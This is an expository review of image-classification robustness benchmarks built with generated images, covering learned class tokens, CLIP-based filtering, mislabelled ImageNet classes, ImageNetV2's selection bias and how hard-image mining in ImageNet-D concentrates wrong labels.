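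Gal and colleagues also found that learned words may capture the general idea of an object but miss its precise shape. Many ImageNet classes contain subtypes that differ mainly in shape. Vendrow and colleagues show side-by-side examples in which tokens corrected the columns of arch bridges and the kind of wolf, but they chose these examples for display, so we can't tell from them how many classes still have the wrong subtype.

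Copying the examples also conflicts with following the rest of the prompt. Gal and colleagues measured copying by generating 64 pictures of each object and calculating their average CLIP similarity to the example pictures. To measure how well the pictures followed the prompt, they used prompts that, for instance, placed the object on the moon, and compared the results with the prompt's text, leaving out the learned word. Embeddings close to those of ordinary words responded well to the prompt but lost details of the object, while embeddings far from them copied the object better but left the rest of the prompt with much less effect. People's rankings of the pictures, 1,200 responses in total, showed the same pattern.

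If this also holds for class tokens, a token that copies ImageNet's plates very closely may be hard to move to the grass, partly because the search rewards anything that helps reproduce the photographs. If most of ImageNet's plates are on tables, the token can encode the tables along with the food. Gal and colleagues tried to keep such details apart by learning one word for what the pictures share and another for each picture, but neither this nor their other extensions improved on a single word. Separate words would not have solved the problem here anyway, because a table that appears in most of the photographs is something they share.

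The 75% score could be high partly because the token's plates in the grass kept more of their usual surroundings than the class-name plates did. The comparison is fair only if both sets show about the same amount of grass.

### Two filters based on CLIP

Vendrow and colleagues keep an image only if its CLIP similarity to each of two captions is above a threshold. One caption describes the object ("a photo of a dog") and the other describes the shift ("a photo on the beach").

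ImageNet* uses a separate threshold for the object in each class. The threshold is the 20th percentile of the CLIP similarities between the caption and the class's real validation photographs, so about ten of the 50 real photographs of plates would fail the test for containing a plate.

The researchers relied more on judgement to set the threshold for the shift. For each shift, they ranked the generated images by similarity to the caption, looked at a few images around each of several percentiles, and chose the lowest percentile at which every image they looked at showed the shift. Each shift has a single threshold for all 1,000 classes.

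For each shift, they generated 50 images per class, or 50,000 in all. The table shows the share of images that remained after filtering, for some of the shifts.

| Requested change | Share of images kept |
|---|---|
| None (base images) | 92.6% |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
| In the snow | 73.2% |
| At night | 61.1% |
| In the rain | 48.3% |
| Orange | 41.0% |
| Embroidery | 33.0% |
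| With a person | 29.9% |

The base images in the first row only had to pass the object filter, and 92.6% of them did. The filter is designed to pass only about 80% of the real photographs, so the generated images match their class names better than ImageNet's photographs do. This is a good sign that they contain the right general kind of object, and it fits the earlier evidence that generators tend to produce typical pictures. It also shows that a high score on this filter doesn't mean an image resembles the source dataset.

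Only the token keeps the class close to ImageNet's. The object filter would probably have accepted the empty plates that started the investigation, since "a photo of a plate" may describe an empty plate better than one covered by a meal.

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) rebuilt ImageNet with real images from LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, by searching only the captions. The result looked distinctly unlike the original. They explain that ImageNet's creators selected pictures by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical ones, and that a caption carries too little information to reproduce that selection. A filter that compares an image with a class name has the same limitation.

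A better check would compare the generated images with the real photographs, for example by measuring the distance between them in CLIP's image space, as Marwood and colleagues did for whole classes. Gal and colleagues warn that CLIP similarity is not very sensitive to shape, so this check would be incomplete. For plates, the simplest method would be to count how many in each set hold food.

### What the crowd workers checked

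Vendrow and colleagues also showed paid workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image that showed a given class, such as "golden retriever". In a separate task, the workers selected every image that showed a given shift, such as "on the beach". Five workers saw each grid, and an image's score was the share of them who selected it.

The test covered base images and five shifts (night, blue, beach, snow and sketch). The grids mixed ImageNet* images with results from a Bing search and a CLIP search of LAION, and included real ImageNet photographs as a control. Workers found both the class and the shift more often in ImageNet*'s images than in Bing's. The LAION images showed the shift about as often, but more often lacked the object. Filtering improved ImageNet*'s scores on both tasks.

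This is good evidence that generation works better than searching for unusual combinations, and that the filters remove some bad images. The grids did not include images that Stable Diffusion had made from class names, so the result doesn't show that class tokens work better than names. The workers also judged each image by its class name. A worker looking for plates would presumably select an empty one, and few people know which kinds of wolf or whiskey jug appear in ImageNet.

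One could test the tokens directly by showing workers a row of real ImageNet photographs and asking which of two generated sets looks more like them, without telling them which set came from the token. This would measure how closely the generated images match the source dataset, which is the purpose of learning tokens.

### Results for 23 shifts

The full benchmark covers shifts in background, weather, lighting, colour and artistic style, as well as added objects. Vendrow and colleagues used it to test ImageNet classifiers with a wide range of architectures, training methods, pre-training and input resolutions. They describe each shift with two measures, absolute impact (the average shift drop) and the ID/OOD slope.

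The slope measures how much of a gain in accuracy on base images carries over to shifted images. To find it, the researchers plot each classifier's accuracy on the shifted images (out-of-distribution, or OOD) against its accuracy on the base images (in-distribution, or ID) and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 means that each percentage point gained on base images brings one more point on shifted images. A slope near 0 means that classifiers with higher accuracy on base images do hardly any better on shifted ones.

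Two shifts can have the same absolute impact and different slopes, as in this invented example with two classifiers.

| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier | Absolute impact | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base images | 60% | 80% | – | – |
| Shift A | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.0 |
| Shift B | 45% | 55% | 20 points | 0.5 |

Under shift A, the stronger classifier keeps its whole lead of 20 points. Under shift B, it loses half of it.

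In the actual benchmark, "in the water" and "studio lighting" had similar absolute impacts, but the slope for water was higher. Lighting shifts generally had lower slopes than background shifts, with attributes such as "red" in between. Pencil sketches and embroidery were far from all the other shifts on the two measures. The researchers conclude that raising accuracy on ImageNet helps much more with some kinds of shift than with others. Their slopes use accuracy on generated base images, so this conclusion also assumes that classifiers that do better on those images do better on real photographs.

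The absolute impacts are harder to compare with one another. Requiring at least five remaining images per class makes each shift's drop a fairer comparison with its own base images. But "with a person" keeps an average of only 15 images per class and "in the grass" keeps 40, so the two drops may come from different sets of classes. A shift could have a small impact because the difficult classes dropped out.

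Filtering can also change which images represent a class. Suppose that 15 of 50 images of a kettle with a person pass the filters, while nearly all the base images do. Those 15 are probably the ones in which the kettle is large and easy to see, because CLIP had to recognize it. The benchmark then compares ordinary base images with the clearest of the shifted ones, which makes the shift look milder than it is. Without the filter, the comparison would include pictures with no kettle at all, which would make the shift look worse. CLIP similarity can't reliably distinguish a missing kettle from one that is hard to recognize. Vendrow and colleagues published the unfiltered images and a record of which ones they removed, so others can check how much the results depend on filtering.

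The five-image minimum also makes the results for individual classes unreliable. With five images, accuracy can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, and a classifier with a true accuracy of 50% would often score 20% or 80%. These errors largely cancel out over hundreds of classes, so the averages can still be reliable.

Some shifts are stronger than others because of how the researchers set them up. They chose each threshold by eye, so the amount of fog that passes one filter isn't necessarily equivalent to the amount of rain that passes another. A stricter threshold for fog would keep thicker fog and probably produce a larger drop in accuracy. Colour shifts are also a problem because colour helps define some classes, so a blue golden retriever, for example, is arguably no longer a golden retriever.

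Images that no longer show the labelled object can also distort the slope. Suppose 30% of the images for some shift are like this, every classifier gets them wrong, and the rest are exactly as easy as the base images. Each classifier's accuracy is then 0.7 times its base accuracy, so the slope is 0.7. The shift would appear to hurt the better classifiers more, even though it doesn't make any image that still shows the object harder to classify.

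Out-of-class images left after filtering probably don't explain the difference in slope between water and studio lighting. The filters kept 60.1% of the water images and 66.6% of the studio lighting images. If a shift that produces more bad images also has more of them left after filtering, water should have the lower slope, but it has the higher one. The classifiers themselves may respond differently to the two shifts, although a count of the out-of-class images left in each set would be better evidence than the share the filters removed.

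## When the original class is itself narrow or wrong

A benchmark that copied ImageNet's plates, including the food on them, would miss the classifier's failure on empty plates, which are common in real kitchens. Whether a benchmark should copy the source dataset's class definition is therefore debatable.

Copying the original class isolates the intended shift, because the plates stay the same sort as ImageNet's. It also keeps accuracy on real photographs a fair comparison.

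The objection to copying a class faithfully is that the copy repeats the dataset's biases and hides any failure on images without those biases. Some ImageNet classes also consist mostly of photographs of the wrong thing, so a benchmark that copies them will test the wrong thing too.

### Tokens tuned with a classifier

Schwartz, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, learned class tokens without photographs. Their method adjusts a new word until a trained classifier recognizes the generated images, whereas Textual Inversion fits the word to example pictures.

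The prompt keeps the ordinary class name and puts the new word in front of it. For ImageNet classes, the new word starts with the embedding of "a", so the first images are close to what Stable Diffusion would have drawn anyway. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Stable Diffusion generates a batch of five images from the prompt.
2. A classifier trained on ImageNet gives each image a probability for every class.
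3. The program calculates the cross-entropy loss, −log p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the classifier's probability that image x shows the wanted class c. The loss is zero if the classifier is certain of c and grows as the probability falls.
4. The program changes the new word's embedding slightly to reduce the loss. The generator and the classifier stay as they are.

To save memory, the program works out the change in step 4 from the last denoising step alone.

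The tokens corrected several wrong senses. Images for "tiger cat" changed from tigers to cats, and images for "Appenzeller" changed from a group of people to a dog. Other corrections were partial. For example, a "beach wagon", a type of car, still appeared on a beach.

The surroundings changed too. For "American lobster", the method produced a lobster on a plate, and for "horizontal bar" it produced mostly athletes in a gym. This happens because the loss falls whenever the classifier becomes more confident, whether the object or its setting caused the change. If the classifier has learned to associate lobsters with plates, adding a plate can reduce the loss, just as improving the claws can.

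Schwartz and colleagues then looked at 100 ImageNet training images from each of the two classes. They found that 55% of the lobster images showed the lobster as food with a plate, and 95% of the horizontal bar images included an athlete. The tokens had therefore captured real patterns in the dataset without access to its photographs.

But only 55% of ImageNet's lobsters are shown as a meal, so a token that always produced a served lobster would exaggerate the pattern. The classifier's loss does not push the token to match the dataset's proportions. The researchers warn that the bias towards one type of image may reflect a local minimum, one of several solutions the search could have settled on. Only two classes were checked this way, so the result shows that a classifier can pass context on to a token, but not how often this happens.

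An ImageNet classifier scored 70.5% on images generated without the tokens and 74.5% on images generated with them. This gain is hard to interpret because the tokens had also been tuned with an ImageNet classifier. In a test on birds, tokens tuned with a classifier for CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, raised a CUB classifier's accuracy from 39.7% to 57.9%. On images of 179 of these species, a classifier trained on another dataset, iNaturalist, improved only from 28.5% to 32.8%. The iNaturalist classifier had the harder task of choosing among 10,000 species, but part of the CUB classifier's larger gain probably comes from the tokens fitting its quirks.

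Learning tokens this way would be risky for a robustness benchmark. The method searches for images that the classifier labels correctly, so it can shrink the base gap without bringing the images any closer to the source dataset. It would also tend to leave out images of a horizontal bar with nobody on it, which are similar to images of an empty plate.

### Experts review the wild animals

A photograph of a horizontal bar with an athlete still matches the label "horizontal bar", but Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, found many ImageNet photographs that do not show what their label says. They recruited 20 experts, all with graduate-level education in the animals concerned, to review the 13,450 validation images in ImageNet's 269 wild animal classes. The experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. The rate was lowest for birds (7%) and highest for reptiles (27%), and in 16 classes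 at least half of the images were mislabeled.

| Class | Wrong images | What many of them show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the Eurasian species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets |

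Most of these mistakes are understandable. A young fox is called a kit, and a ladybird on a leaf looks like a leaf beetle to someone who doesn't know that "leaf beetle" is the name of a family. Luccioni and Rolnick think the image search returned pictures like these and workers without specialist knowledge approved them. Because the errors within a class are alike, a classifier can learn them. The experts checked only validation images, but the training photographs came from the same kind of search and probably contain many of the same errors.

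Suppose a benchmark tests kit foxes in snow. Given the class name, the generator may draw a real kit fox, a small desert species, and the classifier may fail because it has seen very few of them. Given a token learned from ImageNet's photographs, the generator would probably draw a young fox of some other species, which the classifier would label "kit fox" and the benchmark would count as correct. The shift drop from the copied class might measure the effect of snow quite well, but it wouldn't measure how well the classifier recognizes real kit foxes.

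The mislabelled classes also make it harder to judge generators. Sariyildiz and colleagues criticized Stable Diffusion for misrepresenting wild species, including rock crabs. But in the expert review, 96% of ImageNet's validation images in the rock crab class were mislabelled, so a generator that matched those images perfectly would also misrepresent the species.

Although no ImageNet class should contain another, the experts found that 11.9% of the wildlife classes overlap. "Meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate classes, even though a meerkat is a type of mongoose. "Tusker" means an elephant with long tusks, and most tuskers are African elephants, which have their own class. If a classifier labels a generated image of a tusker in the rain "African elephant", the benchmark records an error that the rain didn't cause. The experts also considered 11.5% of class definitions unclear, and some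 classes may have both faults.

Other classes are correct but narrow. Every validation image in the jay class shows a jay, but 62% show the blue jay, which is one of 49 jay species and lives only in the United States and Canada. In five classes of fish, 61.6% of the images include people, often an angler holding up the catch, so a river is an unusual background in these classes.

With narrow classes, the dispute over copying is about weights. A classifier's accuracy on a class is an average over its subtypes:

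accuracy = Σ w_s × a_s

Here w_s is the share of test images that show subtype s, and a_s is the accuracy on that subtype. In an invented example, a classifier gets 90% of blue jays right and 40% of all other jays. With ImageNet's shares, its accuracy is 0.62 × 90% + 0.38 × 40% = 71%. For a birdwatcher in Europe, where there are no blue jays, it is 40%. A benchmark that copies the source dataset uses ImageNet's weights, which are suitable for explaining a score on ImageNet but not for the birdwatcher. Listing the accuracy for each subtype would serve both purposes, because readers could apply their own weights.

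Weights can't fix a class like the black-footed ferret, and new labels can only partly fix it because many of the animals in the wrong images belong to no ImageNet class. Luccioni and Rolnick conclude that ImageNet would need new images, and that in some classes most of the existing images would have to be removed.

### What newer labels change

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. A third of the images show objects from more than one class.

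The 12% figure closely matches the one for wildlife but doesn't confirm it. The seven annotators were not wildlife experts and identified species using online resources. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, a study from earlier in the year that relabelled 625 classes, left out most of the fine-grained wildlife because previous work had found it extremely hard to annotate. For animals, the expert review is still the better source.

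Relabelling also requires choosing which definition of a class to use. The annotators studied the images in each class before labelling them, and rewrote the class's name and definition where these misrepresented the images. A photograph that doesn't fit the WordNet definition can therefore still count as correctly labelled under the revised one. This means the 12% figure measures errors against definitions that are partly based on the photographs.

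The new labels provide some evidence that classifiers learn ImageNet's own use of its class names. On the images with at least one valid class, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6% under the new labels. The accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%, or about 24 images. The annotators rejected the original label and supplied another for 4,150 images. EVA-02 gave an accepted new label for about 1,400 of these. Since its net gain was so small, it must have lost nearly as many correct answers, which means it had given the rejected label for at least a third of the 4,150 images. Some of these answers may be ordinary confusions between lookalikes, but chance alone could not produce so many matches among 1,000 classes.

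Wrong labels can be even more common in test sets whose images were selected because models fail on them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this for ImageNet-Hard.

### Collecting ImageNet's photographs again

Even correctly labeled real photographs can differ enough from ImageNet's to lower accuracy substantially. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for photos from a similar period and showed paid workers grids of 48 candidates with the definition of a class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it as an example of the class.

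The researchers drew three test sets of 10,000 images from the same pool of candidates and removed the incorrect images they found. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same task.

| How they chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
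| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Nobody had requested backgrounds such as grass or snow, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on which photographs Recht and colleagues kept. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and those with higher accuracy on the original set lost slightly less accuracy on the new images. Recht and colleagues took this as evidence against years of tuning having fitted classifiers to the old test images. They attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

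This is puzzling because the matched set should have been about as hard as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the difference to the matching itself. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. Suppose every coin is flipped ten times and only the fair coins that land heads every time are kept. Those fair coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will average five heads on the next ten flips.

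The selection frequencies were noisy in the same way, since each came from about ten workers. The Flickr pool contained many doubtful pictures, and some of them got high scores by luck. The original images had already passed one round of selection, so their high scores were more likely to be accurate.

A simple model in the study shows how the number of workers affects the result. It assumes that the true selection frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The original images follow a similar curve shifted upwards. If n workers judge each picture, the supposedly matched set is a mixture:

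matched set = n/(n + α + β) × original distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × pool distribution

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the mixture still has the distribution of the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers the share falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers brings it to zero.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of the original set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the two sets did not match. They then estimated how accurate classifiers would be if ImageNetV2 had the original's selection frequencies. Reweighting by the new measurements reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also corrected for the noise left in those measurements reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points, which attributes about 8.1 of the 11.7 points to the selection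 of images. A different correction left a gap of 4.6 points, so the exact share depends on the method, but selection explains most of the gap in both cases.

The rest of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 has several possible causes. Workers approved the original images when ImageNet was built and again years later. The new images only needed approval from the later workers, whose standards may have differed. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes part of the drop to photographs with several valid labels. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), about 48% of ImageNetV2's images have more than one. The figure for the original set is uncertain, with counts ranging from 11% to the 33.3% that Volkov and colleagues found through more exhaustive labelling.

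Volkov and colleagues also estimate that ImageNetV2 has at least 436 more wrong labels than it would at the original set's error rate. They found that when two models agreed on an image, their answer contradicted the label more often in ImageNetV2. The estimate assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both sets, which is doubtful if the new photographs are harder. None of these effects can simply be added to the 8.1 points, because workers are also less likely to select a mislabelled or cluttered picture.

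A class definition includes how typical the class's images are, so a generated benchmark can have a base gap even if the generator draws the right subtypes in the right places. The generated images may be less obvious examples of the class than ImageNet's.

The coin problem also applies to CLIP filters. In an invented example, 95% of the base images and 60% of the snow images show the right object, and the filter passes 90% of good images and 20% of bad ones. After filtering, about 1% of the base images are bad, compared with 13% of the snow images. This difference adds to the shift drop.

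ImageNet favors obvious examples, which is a reason to question its class definitions. In the version that Shirali and Hardt built from LAION, almost two-thirds of the classes are more varied than the originals, and classifiers trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on it. CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two datasets, so the new images were not much harder in general, although CLIP may have had an advantage because the researchers used its text encoder to choose them. They found that versions of ImageNetV2 with lower selection frequencies resembled the LAION images more. A benchmark that copies ImageNet's typical pictures will isolate the effect of snow better, but it will be a worse measure of how classifiers handle the variety of pictures that people post under the same name.

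### Grass and empty plates

Failing to recognize plates on grass and failing to recognize empty plates are different problems, and which one matters depends on the reader. A researcher comparing training methods for unfamiliar backgrounds needs to measure the effect of grass, which requires the same kind of plate with and without it. For that purpose, it makes sense to copy ImageNet's plates, even if nearly all of them hold food. An engineer building a machine that clears tables needs to know about empty plates. The two problems also need different fixes. Adding photographs of full plates on lawns to the training set would do little for a classifier that doesn't recognize an empty plate on a table.

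## ImageNet-D and the effect of keeping only hard images

Vendrow and colleagues kept an image in ImageNet* if it passed their CLIP filters, whether or not classifiers recognized the object. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) kept only images that several classifiers got wrong. This method, called hard-image mining, produces a test set on which other models also do badly. It is hard to tell why, because mining lowers scores by itself and also favours images that don't show the labelled object or show an unusual version of it.

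Zhang and colleagues presented ImageNet-D at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, in June 2024. Rusak et al. (2022) had already used the name for an unrelated dataset of paintings, sketches and other styles of picture.

### From 61,811 combinations to 4,835 images

Zhang and colleagues started with the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, such as backpacks, benches and ladles. They combined each class with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials from Broden, a dataset of labelled visual concepts. This gave 61,811 combinations, each meant to vary only the background, the texture or the material. They generated images for every combination with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and labelled each image with the class named in its prompt.

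| Intended shift | Number used | Example prompt | CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy before mining | Images in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A backpack in the wheat field | 95.79% | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | A knitted backpack | 94.02% | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A backpack made of leather | 93.75% | 573 |

Four "surrogate models", three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then classified every image in this pool. An image stayed in only if all four models misclassified it. After people checked the remaining images, 4,835 were left.

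The researchers tried between one and eight surrogates and chose four. With each added surrogate, the surviving images became harder for three models not used in the selection, but difficulty rose more slowly after the fourth.

### Scores on the finished set

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. ResNet-101 scored 67.7% on ImageNet and 12.6% on ImageNet-D. ViT-L/16, a transformer trained to classify images, fell from 68.7% to 9.3%, and CLIP ViT-B/16, which was not a surrogate, fell from 68.0% to 21.9%. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on ImageNet-D too.

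The tested models also include some that answer questions about images in ordinary language. MiniGPT-4 scored 72.0% and LLaVA 49.7%, but these figures aren't comparable with the others because these models chose between only two classes. To get answers they could score, the researchers offered them the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. Guessing would give 50%, so LLaVA did no better than chance. On the images with changed materials it scored 36.3%, so it usually chose the wrong class.

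Some of these models are closely related to the surrogates. LLaVA-1.5, which scored 72.0%, processes images with CLIP ViT-L/14-336, according to the model list in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. That network was one of the four surrogates, so LLaVA-1.5's errors are weak evidence that the images are also hard for independent models.

Zhang and colleagues also remark that LLaVA-NeXT does worse than LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D, although it does better on other tests. This is true of the version they discuss, which uses a different language model from LLaVA-1.5 and scored 64.8%. The supplement to *ImageNet-D* lists another version that uses the same language model as LLaVA-1.5 and scored 72.9%.

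### CLIP found the unmined images easy

Before mining, CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly labelled about 94 to 96% of the generated images, which showed objects with odd backgrounds, textures and materials. It scored about 20 points lower on ImageNet's photographs, at 74.64%, and 66.91% on ObjectNet's. This comparison assumes that CLIP chose from the same list of classes each time, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether it did.

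ImageNet-D generated no base images, such as backpacks with no requested background, so the shift drop can't be calculated. The pool scores do give an upper limit. Base accuracy can't exceed 100%, so adding a background lowered this model's accuracy by at most 4.2 points on average. The limit is 6.0 points for textures and 6.3 for materials.

These are averages, and a few of the 468 backgrounds could still do serious harm. The ceiling also applies only to CLIP ViT-L/14, the only model with a reported score on the whole pool. CLIP may have had an advantage, because Stable Diffusion uses the same kind of text encoder. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet could have scored much lower.

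### Mining ordinary photographs

Zhang and colleagues also applied the four-surrogate rule to real ImageNet photographs, then tested three other models on the survivors.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs that all four surrogates got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA (two options) | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 (two options) | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

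They conclude that generated images are about as good as photographs at revealing failures that models share. But the table also shows how much mining alone lowers scores. Nobody had changed the backgrounds or materials of the objects in these photographs, yet CLIP ViT-B/16's score still fell by 57 points, compared with 46 on ImageNet-D. The low scores on ImageNet-D therefore can't be attributed to backgrounds, textures or materials, since mining could produce scores this low even if none of the three had any effect.

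A score on a mined set mostly measures how much a model's failures overlap with those of the surrogates. Suppose that unusual backgrounds have no effect, and every model gets 95% of a pool right with or without them. A fifth model would also get about 95% of the mined images right if its failures were unrelated to the surrogates', but it might get 20% if it tended to fail on the same images.

The share of images kept after mining would be better evidence about the effect of backgrounds than accuracy on the kept images is. If all four surrogates misclassified 1% of plain backpacks and 3% of backpacks in swimming pools, that would be some evidence that swimming pools cause errors. One would still have to check that the extra misclassified images really showed backpacks.

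Mining is a good way to find individual failures worth studying. CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket, and a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks. When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve the ImageNet photographs most similar to some of their images, they found photographs with similar backgrounds, or with objects that belong in such places. These examples suggest that the background affects CLIP's predictions, although the researchers picked them for display. The generator may also have contributed to the errors. Du and colleagues saw Stable Diffusion draw a feather in the shape of a salmon, so a plunger generated on a badminton court could look partly like a racket.

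Four training methods that make a ResNet-50 more robust on ImageNet-C did not improve its accuracy on ImageNet-D, which was 10.2% without them and between 8.8% and 10.1% with them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that ImageNet-C doesn't represent real robustness. Another explanation could be that many ImageNet-D objects look unlike the ones in ImageNet, in which case there is little reason to expect training against blur and noise to help.

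### How mining concentrates out-of-class images

A classifier nearly always fails on an out-of-class image, one that doesn't contain the labelled object, so mining for hard images keeps most of these and discards most of the good ones. In a hypothetical example, a generator makes 10,000 images, of which 200 (2%) are out-of-class. A classifier gets 600 of the 10,000 wrong, including 180 of the out-of-class images. Keeping only those 600 raises the out-of-class share from 2% to 30%.

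The general formula, which also appears in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, is

θ = π × c / f

where π is the share of out-of-class images in the pool, c is the share of those that survive mining, f is the share of all images that survive, and θ is the share of out-of-class images among the survivors. Here, 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.06 = 0.30.

Using more surrogates tends to raise θ. One model may fail on a difficult picture of a backpack while another gets it right, but nearly all models fail when the picture contains no backpack. If an image is kept only when four models fail on it, perhaps 160 of the 200 out-of-class images survive and only 140 of the other 9,800, so more than half of the mined set is out-of-class.

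The same formula applies to images that show the right class in a form the source dataset rarely includes. For example, mining would fill the plate class with empty plates even if the generator drew only a few. Human checkers could remove out-of-class images but would have no reason to remove an empty plate.

### The 2026 audit of failure-selected benchmarks

Haolin Guo, a researcher at Meta, measured this concentration on real photographs in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, dated November 2026. A wrong label on a photograph has the same effect as an out-of-class image, because the classifier is marked wrong even when it recognizes the object. Guo checked the labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, mainly against the new labels from Volkov and colleagues. He then used 103 public classifiers to imitate hundreds of selection rules and counted the wrong labels among the images the rules kept.

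| Images kept | Share of all images | Share of these with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet-D's four surrogates fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |

The strictest rule in the table kept about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs and less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Many of the correctly labelled photographs it kept showed several objects. Someone building a hard benchmark wants correctly labelled photographs of a single object that every model misidentified, and only 11% of the photographs kept were of this kind.

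The share of wrong labels depended more on how many images the rule kept than on how Guo made it stricter. When he added models until the rule kept half as many images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.34. A curve fitted to one group of classifiers predicted that 41.5% of labels would be wrong under ImageNet-D's rule, almost exactly what he measured.

This evidence is about the selection method and applies only indirectly to ImageNet-D. Guo did not examine ImageNet-D's images, and Volkov and colleagues left them out of their check of later test sets. The 41.4% comes from applying the four-surrogate rule to ImageNet's photographs, 11.1% of which had wrong labels to begin with. The share of out-of-class images in Zhang and colleagues' pool is unknown, and they had people check the images that the rule kept.

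It does suggest that the checkers had many mislabelled images to remove. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Guo's curve underestimated the share of mislabelled images left by the strictest rules. Less than 1% of the test labels were wrong, but about half of the few images that survived those rules were mislabelled. Guo attributes this to good classifiers rarely misclassifying correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, so few of those images survive. ImageNet-D's pool resembles CIFAR-10 in this respect, at least for CLIP, which classified about 95% of it correctly.

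The audit also suggests that uncorrected wrong labels alone don't explain why the mined photographs were harder than ImageNet-D in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. If 41.4% of the photographs were mislabelled, as in Guo's replay, and CLIP ViT-B/16 got none of those right, its overall accuracy of 11.09% would mean 18.9% on the correctly labelled photographs, which is still below its 21.9% on ImageNet-D.

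Another of Guo's tests separates the effect of selection from that of wrong labels more directly. Guo selected the 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers got wrong. Two independent relabellings agreed that 444 of these showed only the labelled class. Guo then tested 36 models that were not used in the selection. They averaged 79% accuracy on all validation images, 22% on the 5,735 and 44% on the 444. Even with verified labels and no intended shift, these models scored 35 points lower on the selected photographs than on the full validation set.

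### Checks on other mined benchmarks

ImageNet-Hard shows that a careful clean-up can leave many errors behind. The dataset keeps images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. The ImageNet-Hard paper reports removing 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimates that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. About half of the set's 10,980 images come from ImageNet. Guo looked up most of those among the new labels and found that 32% had no correct label. For the other half, he relied on one volunteer, who judged 41% of the labels wrong, excluding images the volunteer could not decide on.

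Correcting the labels changed the scores less than these figures suggest. On the ImageNet half, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo accepted the new labels in addition to the old ones. When he accepted only the new labels and scored only the images that contain an ImageNet class, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The second method no longer counts answers that match a wrong label as correct, and the model lost nearly as much from this as it gained from the new labels. The ranking of the models changed little.

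The same volunteer judged a much smaller share of ImageNet-A's labels wrong. Its creators collected web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong in ten different crops, and then people picked out the clear pictures of single objects. The volunteer judged 10% of the labels wrong (95% confidence interval 5 to 16%), which is no higher than ImageNet's own rate. This estimate is based on 140 images, because the volunteer found another 60 unclear. Volkov and colleagues had estimated from two models' answers that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels (5.8%) were wrong, which is compatible with Guo's figure.

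When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's selection rule to ImageNet photographs, 24.1% of the selected images had wrong labels. The finished ImageNet-A has a lower error rate, which suggests that people removed many of the mislabeled images, although the original web photographs may also have had fewer errors.

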